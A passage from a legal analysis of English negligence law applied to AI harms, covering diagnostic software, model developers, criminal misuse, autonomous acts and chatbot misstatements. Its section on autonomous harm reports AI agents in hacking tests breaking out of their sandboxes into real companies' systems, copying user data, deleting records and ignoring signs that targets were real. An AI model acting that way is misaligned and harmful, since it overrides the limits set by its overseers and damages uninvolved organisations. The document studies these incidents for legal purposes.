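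Their example, as reported in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), closely matches the patient's case. A trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from a company and uses it in patient care. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the company for a defect, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare it has taken responsibility for providing. A&O Shearman understand this to apply even if the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's maker.

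In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), the leading case on non-delegable duties, a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that an outside contractor ran for the council. The Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, but one of Lord Sumption's conditions for such a duty was that the contractor had been negligent in the very task the defendant gave it. If that condition applies to software, a patient injured by an AI tool must still prove that the toolmaker was careless, and has no claim if reasonable care would not have prevented the error.

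It is also uncertain whether buying software counts as delegation. A hospital that sends its scans to an outside radiology firm has clearly delegated the reading of them, while one that buys a thermometer has delegated nothing to its maker. Software that interprets scans falls somewhere between the two, though the more the hospital relies on its output, the more it resembles the outside firm.

### Suing the toolmaker

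The UKJT thought that the developer of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The UKJT cited Hollis v Dow Corning (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held the maker of a breast implant liable to a patient because it had not adequately warned her surgeon that the implant might rupture. A manufacturer can often discharge its duty to the patient by warning the doctor, but only if the doctor learns enough to judge the risk.

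The condition about detection also has a parallel in Donoghue v Stevenson, where nobody could check the ginger beer on its way to the consumer. A toolmaker will argue that a radiologist examines every scan, which is a good answer if the error is obvious but a poor one if the hospital bought the tool to find what radiologists miss. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which researchers call automation bias. On this reasoning, the manufacturer cases support a duty for errors that a radiologist could not be expected to catch. This is an inference from a case about a drink, and a court might not accept it.

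The tool also resembles an inspector, because it examines something and reports on its condition. Perrett supports the patient here, since the inspector who passed an unsafe aircraft owed a duty to the injured passenger. The toolmaker would cite Marc Rich and argue that it only advised a hospital that was primarily responsible, as the surveyor had advised the shipowners. But Marc Rich has much less force against a claim for bodily injury, and hospitals have no equivalent of the Hague Rules. Perrett is also an imperfect comparison, because the inspector looked at one particular aircraft and could have refused to approve it, whereas a toolmaker's staff may never see the patient's scan and cannot stop a radiologist from overruling the software.

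The toolmaker's best argument is that it did not give the patient cancer, and neither comparison answers it. The snail and the propeller hurt people who would otherwise have been unharmed, whereas software that misses a tumour only fails to provide a benefit, and strangers generally have no duty to provide one. The trust cannot use this argument because it took on the patient's care.

A possible reply comes from Tindall, where the Supreme Court compared what happened with what would have happened without the defendant. If the radiologist would have found the tumour alone, but looked less carefully because the software had marked the scan as clear, the software left the patient worse off. It made no difference if the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway. The company must also have had reason to know that its software could make radiologists less careful, but a medical software company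 should know about this effect, which is called automation bias. This too is an analogy that no English court has yet drawn.

If a court decided that the claim was novel, it would turn to the three ingredients:

- **Foreseeability.** This should give the patient little trouble, because a missed tumour is exactly the harm that the tool is there to prevent.
- **Proximity.** The toolmaker knows that each output concerns one patient and that a doctor will use it for one purpose, which is to decide what to do next. Touche Ross knew nothing so specific about how investors would use Fidelity's accounts. The number of patients may be large, but it is limited to people whose scans the tool has read.
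- **Fair, just and reasonable.** The toolmaker can test its product and insure against claims, and the patient can do neither. Against that, the toolmaker and the trust may have agreed in their contract who bears the risk, and a duty to patients could upset the agreement, much as Lord Steyn feared in Marc Rich. A duty might also make useful software more expensive.

The case for a duty seems stronger. A contract between the trust and the company that made the tool can still settle who ultimately pays, without depriving the patient of a claim. A duty would require the company to take reasonable care in building and testing the tool. It would not make the company liable for every missed tumour, since even a careful company's product will make some mistakes.

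The UKJT also thought that a developer might owe a duty by assuming responsibility, and that this was more likely if the developer had already issued updates to deal with risks of harm. It relied on Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association (2023), in which a company said that thieves had taken its cryptocurrency and that the developers of the underlying software should help. The Court of Appeal held that the developers arguably owed cryptocurrency owners fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty), partly because they controlled the software and corrected its bugs. The court was deciding only whether the claim deserved a trial, and the case concerned lost assets, so it gives limited help to someone with a physical injury.

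A&O Shearman noted that the UKJT's view might discourage companies from fixing dangerous software, since a fix could expose them to a duty. They thought this unlikely in practice, because a company that leaves a known fault unfixed makes injury more likely and may be in breach if a court finds a duty on other grounds. Sending out a correction also shows that the company knew about the error and could do something about it, and both points help to establish a duty under the UKJT's own test for toolmakers.

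### Suing the company that trained the model

The claim against the foundation model developer is the weakest. The UKJT thought a developer might owe a duty for foreseeable harm from a foreseeable use of its model, but would be unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. People can use a general-purpose model for so many things that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the particular use.

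No established category of duty obviously covers the model's developer. The nearest is probably the manufacturer of a component, since the toolmaker took the model, adapted it and sold the result as its own product. The toolmaker could also examine the model before selling it, and was much better placed to do so than a radiologist looking at a single result. If the toolmaker never tested whether the model could read scans, the developer has a good argument that the toolmaker is at fault.

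The three ingredients give a similar result. Foreseeability depends on what the developer knew. A company that advertises its model for medical imaging should expect that use, while one that forbids medical use has a stronger argument that it could not foresee it. Proximity is weak because the developer may not know that the tool or the hospital exists. On fairness, a court may worry about a duty to everyone whom any application might injure, which is close to the indeterminate liability that troubled the Lords in Caparo. A developer might still owe a duty if it knew about a serious defect and hid it from toolmakers, since they could not then protect patients from it. That follows from the reasoning in Hollis, but no English case establishes it.

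These difficulties are smaller when the company that trained the model also offers it directly to the public. In Raine v OpenAI, a Californian case that Mandagere mentions, the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to Mr Raine's suicide by encouraging his suicidal thoughts and dissuading him from telling his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. In a case like this, there is no hospital or toolmaker between the developer and the person harmed, and the developer could foresee that distressed people would talk to its product.

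### Waiting for a ruling

English courts have had little chance to decide these questions. In August 2026 Mishcon de Reya wrote that it remained to be seen how English law would react when claims over AI harms reached the courts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

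Those claims may not settle whether manufacturers owe patients a duty. A patient who can recover from a trust has little reason to pursue the manufacturer as well, which would require extensive technical evidence. NHS Resolution advises trusts to use contracts that require appropriate indemnity cover from manufacturers and set out a clear route for recovering money. A trust with such a contract can enforce it without proving that the manufacturer owed the patient a duty. The question is more likely to reach a judge when a trust has a poor contract, or when someone is injured by software they used without a professional involved.

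## Misuse by others, autonomous actions and financial loss

Unlike the patient with the missed tumour, other people harmed by AI may be unable to complain that a tool failed at its job. A criminal may have used a model that worked properly, a model may have done something nobody asked for, or a false answer may have cost someone money without physically injuring anyone. These claims are further from the settled duties of care. The most useful recent English case on deliberate misuse concerns an old oil tanker.

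### The sale of the Maran Centaurus

Mohammed Khalil Mollah fell to his death on 30 March 2018 while dismantling a tanker, the Maran Centaurus, in the shipyards of Chattogram, Bangladesh, where he had worked for about nine years. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021) describes how crews drove ships onto the mudflats there and workers took them apart by hand from the top down, without scaffolding or harnesses. His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran (UK) rather than the yard or his employer. Maran (UK) was an English shipbroker related to the ship's owner, and it had arranged the sale for scrap.

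In August 2017 Maran negotiated a price of over $16 million with Hsejar, a company that bought old ships and resold them to breakers. The high price and the small amount of fuel in the tanks both suggested that the ship would go to Bangladesh, so the court assumed that Maran knew where it would end up. Safer yards existed but cost more. Of the 11 million tonnes of oil tankers broken up in 2018, Chinese and Turkish yards handled only 80,000. The contract required Hsejar to choose a yard with good safety practices, but Norton Rose Fulbright (2021) report evidence that the seller, the buyer and the broker all knew that such clauses meant nothing in practice.

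Maran asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial, so the judges had to decide only whether it was bound to fail. Begum argued first that the ship was a dangerous product, like the ginger beer in Donoghue. The court doubted this, because the snail was already in the bottle when it left the factory, whereas the danger to Mollah came from the way the yard worked. She also argued that Maran had created a source of danger, which is an exception to the general rule that people are not liable for harm done by others. The court called this an unusual extension of the existing cases, but thought both arguments good enough to go to trial. Lord Justice Coulson suggested that Maran could have made some of the payments depend on delivery to an approved yard.

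The decision therefore shows only that such a duty is arguable. Heppinstall (2021), in *Court of Appeal refuses to strike out novel foreign ship breaking yard*, pointed out that neither Coulson nor the High Court judge thought the claim would be easy to establish. Begum had also started her claim twelve days after the one-year limit under Bangladeshi law. The court left open whether holding her to that limit would cause undue hardship, and CMS's *The law of tort does not stand still* warned that the claim might fail on this point.

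### Knives and general-purpose models

The UKJT thought it "not impossible" that an AI developer could be liable on the same basis. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT had in mind a developer that knows its model can cause certain kinds of harm in the wrong hands and builds it without suitable safeguards. It expected such cases to be rare and thought the facts would have to be more extreme for more general-purpose systems. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the two situations in which the UKJT would consider liability for a bad actor's misuse: the AI was obviously dangerous, or the defendant had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used that power but did not.

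The UKJT compared developers to knife makers, who know that some buyers will stab people but are not generally liable when they do. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation between the maker and the injury.

A&O Shearman doubted the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm than misuse of a knife. They had in mind warnings from security agencies that new models could greatly increase the threat of cyberattacks. But they said liability would still be very rare, because English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

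The objection about scale is weaker than it looks, because the seriousness of a possible injury normally affects how much care a defendant must take once a duty exists, but does not create a relationship with the victim. A danger that threatens everyone also makes it harder to say whom the developer should have had in mind. In Hill, the House of Lords rejected the claim partly because the murdered woman had been one of a vast number of potential victims. In Dorset Yacht, by contrast, the yachts lay close to the island from which the boys escaped.

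The reply is strong against a claim by a business that loses sales in a cyberattack, but considerably weaker against a claim by someone who is physically hurt, because judges developed the fear of indeterminate liability mainly in cases about lost money. A car manufacturer, for example, owes a duty to anyone whom a defective brake might injure, however many people that is.

A better objection to the knife comparison is that knife makers have no control over a knife once they have sold it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what users ask for, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and close a user's account. It can often do so without making the model useless to everyone else, whereas a knife maker cannot make a kitchen knife that cuts food but cannot injure people. This control fits the UKJT's own exception for defendants with the power to prevent misuse, and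 resembles the exception in Tofaris and Steel's list for special control over a source of danger. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of that control and is then more like the knife maker, though its choice of safeguards before release matters more.

Begum v Maran is of limited help to a victim of AI misuse. Maran allegedly knew that a particular ship would go to a dangerous yard, while a developer usually knows only that some of its millions of users will do harm. The yard was also careless rather than criminal, and a deliberate crime is more likely than carelessness to break the chain of causation.

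The claim would be strongest if the developer knew about a particular user. Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several weeks that he plans to attack his former partner. The company's monitoring software alerts its staff, who do nothing, and he attacks her. If the chatbot only received his messages, the company is in much the same position as the police in Michael, who had been told of a specific threat and still owed no duty in negligence. If the chatbot helped him plan the attack, the victim can argue that the company contributed to the danger and could have stopped doing so at any time. She would still have to prove that the help made a difference.

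A&O Shearman expect that, even if a court found a duty of care, most established developers would point to their extensive safeguards as evidence of reasonable care. They add that developers may try to limit their liability by contract. Such a limit may work against a user, but the victim of an attack has not agreed to the chatbot's terms of use.

### When nobody gave the order

The UKJT was much readier to hold companies liable when an AI system does harm on its own than when someone misuses it. Pinsent Masons report that it thought a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous harm "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system could do, how autonomous it was and how closely someone should have supervised it. Freshfields explain that the UKJT distinguished autonomous acts from misuse because an AI system is not a legal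 person. If its act broke the chain of causation, as a human decision might, the victim might have nobody to sue.

This is mainly a conclusion about causation, so a claimant must still establish a duty. Its exception could also be wide, because the more autonomous a system is, the more easily its developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act, the same difficulty that arose over hospital receptionists in Darnley. A&O Shearman report that the UKJT itself accepted that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law.

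Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* notes that the UKJT published its statement in the same month OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. In one incident the model downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records.

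Suppose the developer and the company are both English. The company pays for an investigation, restores its records and loses a week's sales because it took its website offline. It has no contract with the developer and sues in negligence.

A claimant has to show only that harm of this kind was foreseeable, not that anyone could have predicted its extent or how it would come about. The developer would say that it could not foresee the break-in because it believed the test was sealed. Anthropic also said that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. But the developer had told the model to break into a computer, and the obvious risk if the seal failed was that the model would break into somebody else's. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models.

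Anthropic's published findings have made it harder to argue that such acts are unforeseeable. In a simulated version of the most worrying incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Publishing such figures gives future claimants evidence, but keeping them secret would not help a developer much, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

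Proximity is less certain. The developer had no dealings with the company and may never have heard of it. But the developer set the model its task and controlled the test, much as the officers in Dorset Yacht had charge of the boys. The yachts in that case were near the island where the boys were staying, whereas a model with an internet connection can reach almost any business in the world. The company's best answer is that only the owners of systems the model actually entered could sue, just as only the person who drank the ginger beer in Donoghue v Stevenson could sue its maker.

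If a court went on to consider fairness, the developer could argue that these tests are meant to make models safer and that liability would discourage them. Lord Steyn had a similar worry about ship surveys in *Marc Rich*, but it has less force here because the precautions were not very demanding. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggested checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it. The developer might also blame the outside firm that built the test. That could be a good answer if the only fault was the open connection, which is roughly how Anthropic saw the matter in July. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their targets were real. It would be harder to blame the outside firm for that, because it did not train the models.

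The claim is most likely to fail because of the type of loss. A claimant who has lost only money generally has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards them, and a developer assumes none towards a company whose systems its model breaks into by mistake. The company would therefore try to show that the model had damaged its property.

Deleting records is easier to argue as property damage than copying them, because copying leaves the original intact. Deleting a file alters the disk that holds it, and in R v Whiteley (1991) that was enough to convict a hacker of criminal damage. But in Your Response v Datateam (2014), the judges held that nobody could have physical possession of an electronic database. Neither case concerned negligence, so it remains open whether deletion counts as property damage in a negligence claim.

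Even if deletion counts as damage, the company could recover only the losses that followed from it. In Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), workmen carelessly cut the electricity supply to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on other work it could not do while the power was off. On that approach, the company might recover the cost of restoring its records, but probably not the week's lost sales or the cost of finding out what the model had copied.

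The result would be very different if the model had entered a hospital's system and deleted a patient's allergy record, and a doctor had then given the wrong drug as a result. The patient would have a physical injury, so they would not need to show that the developer had assumed responsibility. The UKJT's "highly likely" is easier to accept for the patient's claim than for the company's.

### Answers from a chatbot

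False information usually causes financial loss too. Since Hedley Byrne, someone who relies on a careless statement can sometimes recover such a loss. But the claimant has to sue whoever made the statement, and a chatbot is not a legal person. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT's solution is that a person or company must have made the statement, had it made on their behalf, or adopted it. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, for example in customer service, is likely to count as having made the chatbot's statements, but the company that developed the underlying model or application probably is not.

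A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in Moffatt v Air Canada (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars. The barrister Jasper Wong, writing in *Counsel* magazine, notes that the tribunal found a duty of care without citing any authority for it. Moffatt was also a customer, so the case gives little help to claimants who had no dealings with the company they are suing.

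A disclaimer can affect who counts as the maker of a statement. The UKJT thought that a provider is less likely to count as the maker if it clearly labels answers as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed them, though it might still imply something about how well it had tested the tool. A disclaimer can also limit what the provider has taken responsibility for, as the bank's did in Hedley Byrne. Wong doubts that a general warning would always be enough. He argues that if a person gave detailed legal advice for a fee, it would be odd for a standard disclaimer to remove their duty entirely. He thinks that a company which markets an "intelligent assistant" may have to provide information of the standard expected from a human secretary. A court would also have to consider the statute under which the surveyor's disclaimer failed in Smith v Eric S Bush.

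These arguments concern people who use the chatbot. Suppose a firm managing a block of flats offers its residents a chatbot. A resident asks whether the building has passed its fire inspection, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. She forwards the answer to a man thinking of buying her flat. He pays the full price and then discovers the flat is worth much less.

The buyer's position is close to Caparo's. He relied on information that the managing firm had provided to somebody else for another purpose. The firm did not know about the sale, or that its answer would reach him, so it lacked the knowledge that Lord Bridge looked for in the maker of a statement. It might well have foreseen that a resident would pass on an answer, but foreseeability was not enough to create a duty in Caparo, where Touche Ross could foresee that bidders would read Fidelity's accounts.

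The buyer would have a better case if the resident had typed that her buyer needed the answer before signing a contract the next day. The chatbot could then have tailored its reply to a particular person and transaction, which an auditor's certificate never does. But perhaps nobody at the firm read the conversation, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that appears only in its chatbot's records. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a case about contracts between automated trading programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. That test gives little guidance for a chatbot, because its programmers cannot know what users will tell it. A firm that chooses to let software answer enquiries should probably not be better off than one whose receptionist reads them, but no English court has decided the point.

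### Rights on paper

The Ada Lovelace Institute was much less confident than the UKJT about how well English law protects people. Its study of AI assistants, *The Regulation of Delegation*, concluded that the law of England and Wales "provides insufficient protection against harms" likely to result from these assistants, as quoted in Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*. The study drew on legal analysis by the law firm AWO and appeared on 1 December 2025, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

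*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a study of four imaginary AI assistants. One offers emotional support but misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse. Another manages a user's shopping and investments badly. A third gives wrong advice about housing or benefits claims, and the fourth gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant. The study found significant gaps in legal protection in all four cases. Users would struggle to get evidence of how the assistant had behaved in their own case, and it was unclear what standard of care a developer had to meet. If an assistant invents a legal rule, for example, the developer has not necessarily been careless.

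The UKJT, by contrast, saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI failures, although the Law Gazette quotes its acknowledgement that this did not appear to have happened yet. The two conclusions are compatible, because the UKJT asked whether English law has principles that a court could apply, while the institute was more concerned with whether an injured person could use them. The UKJT did address the problem of evidence, suggesting that courts could draw inferences against a company that had failed to keep proper records. That helps someone who has already brought a claim, but the cost of litigation may stop many people from bringing one. Wong finds it hard to see why an individual misled by ChatGPT would think it worthwhile to sue OpenAI.

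Some of the harms in the study would fall outside negligence even if litigation were free, the evidence better and the standard of care clearer. Courts do not award compensation for a change in someone's political opinions or for distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. The people in the study were all users, who may have a contract or rights under consumer law, whereas the flat buyer has neither against the managing firm. The UKJT accepted that where nobody is at fault and no strict liability applies, the loss stays with the person who suffered it.
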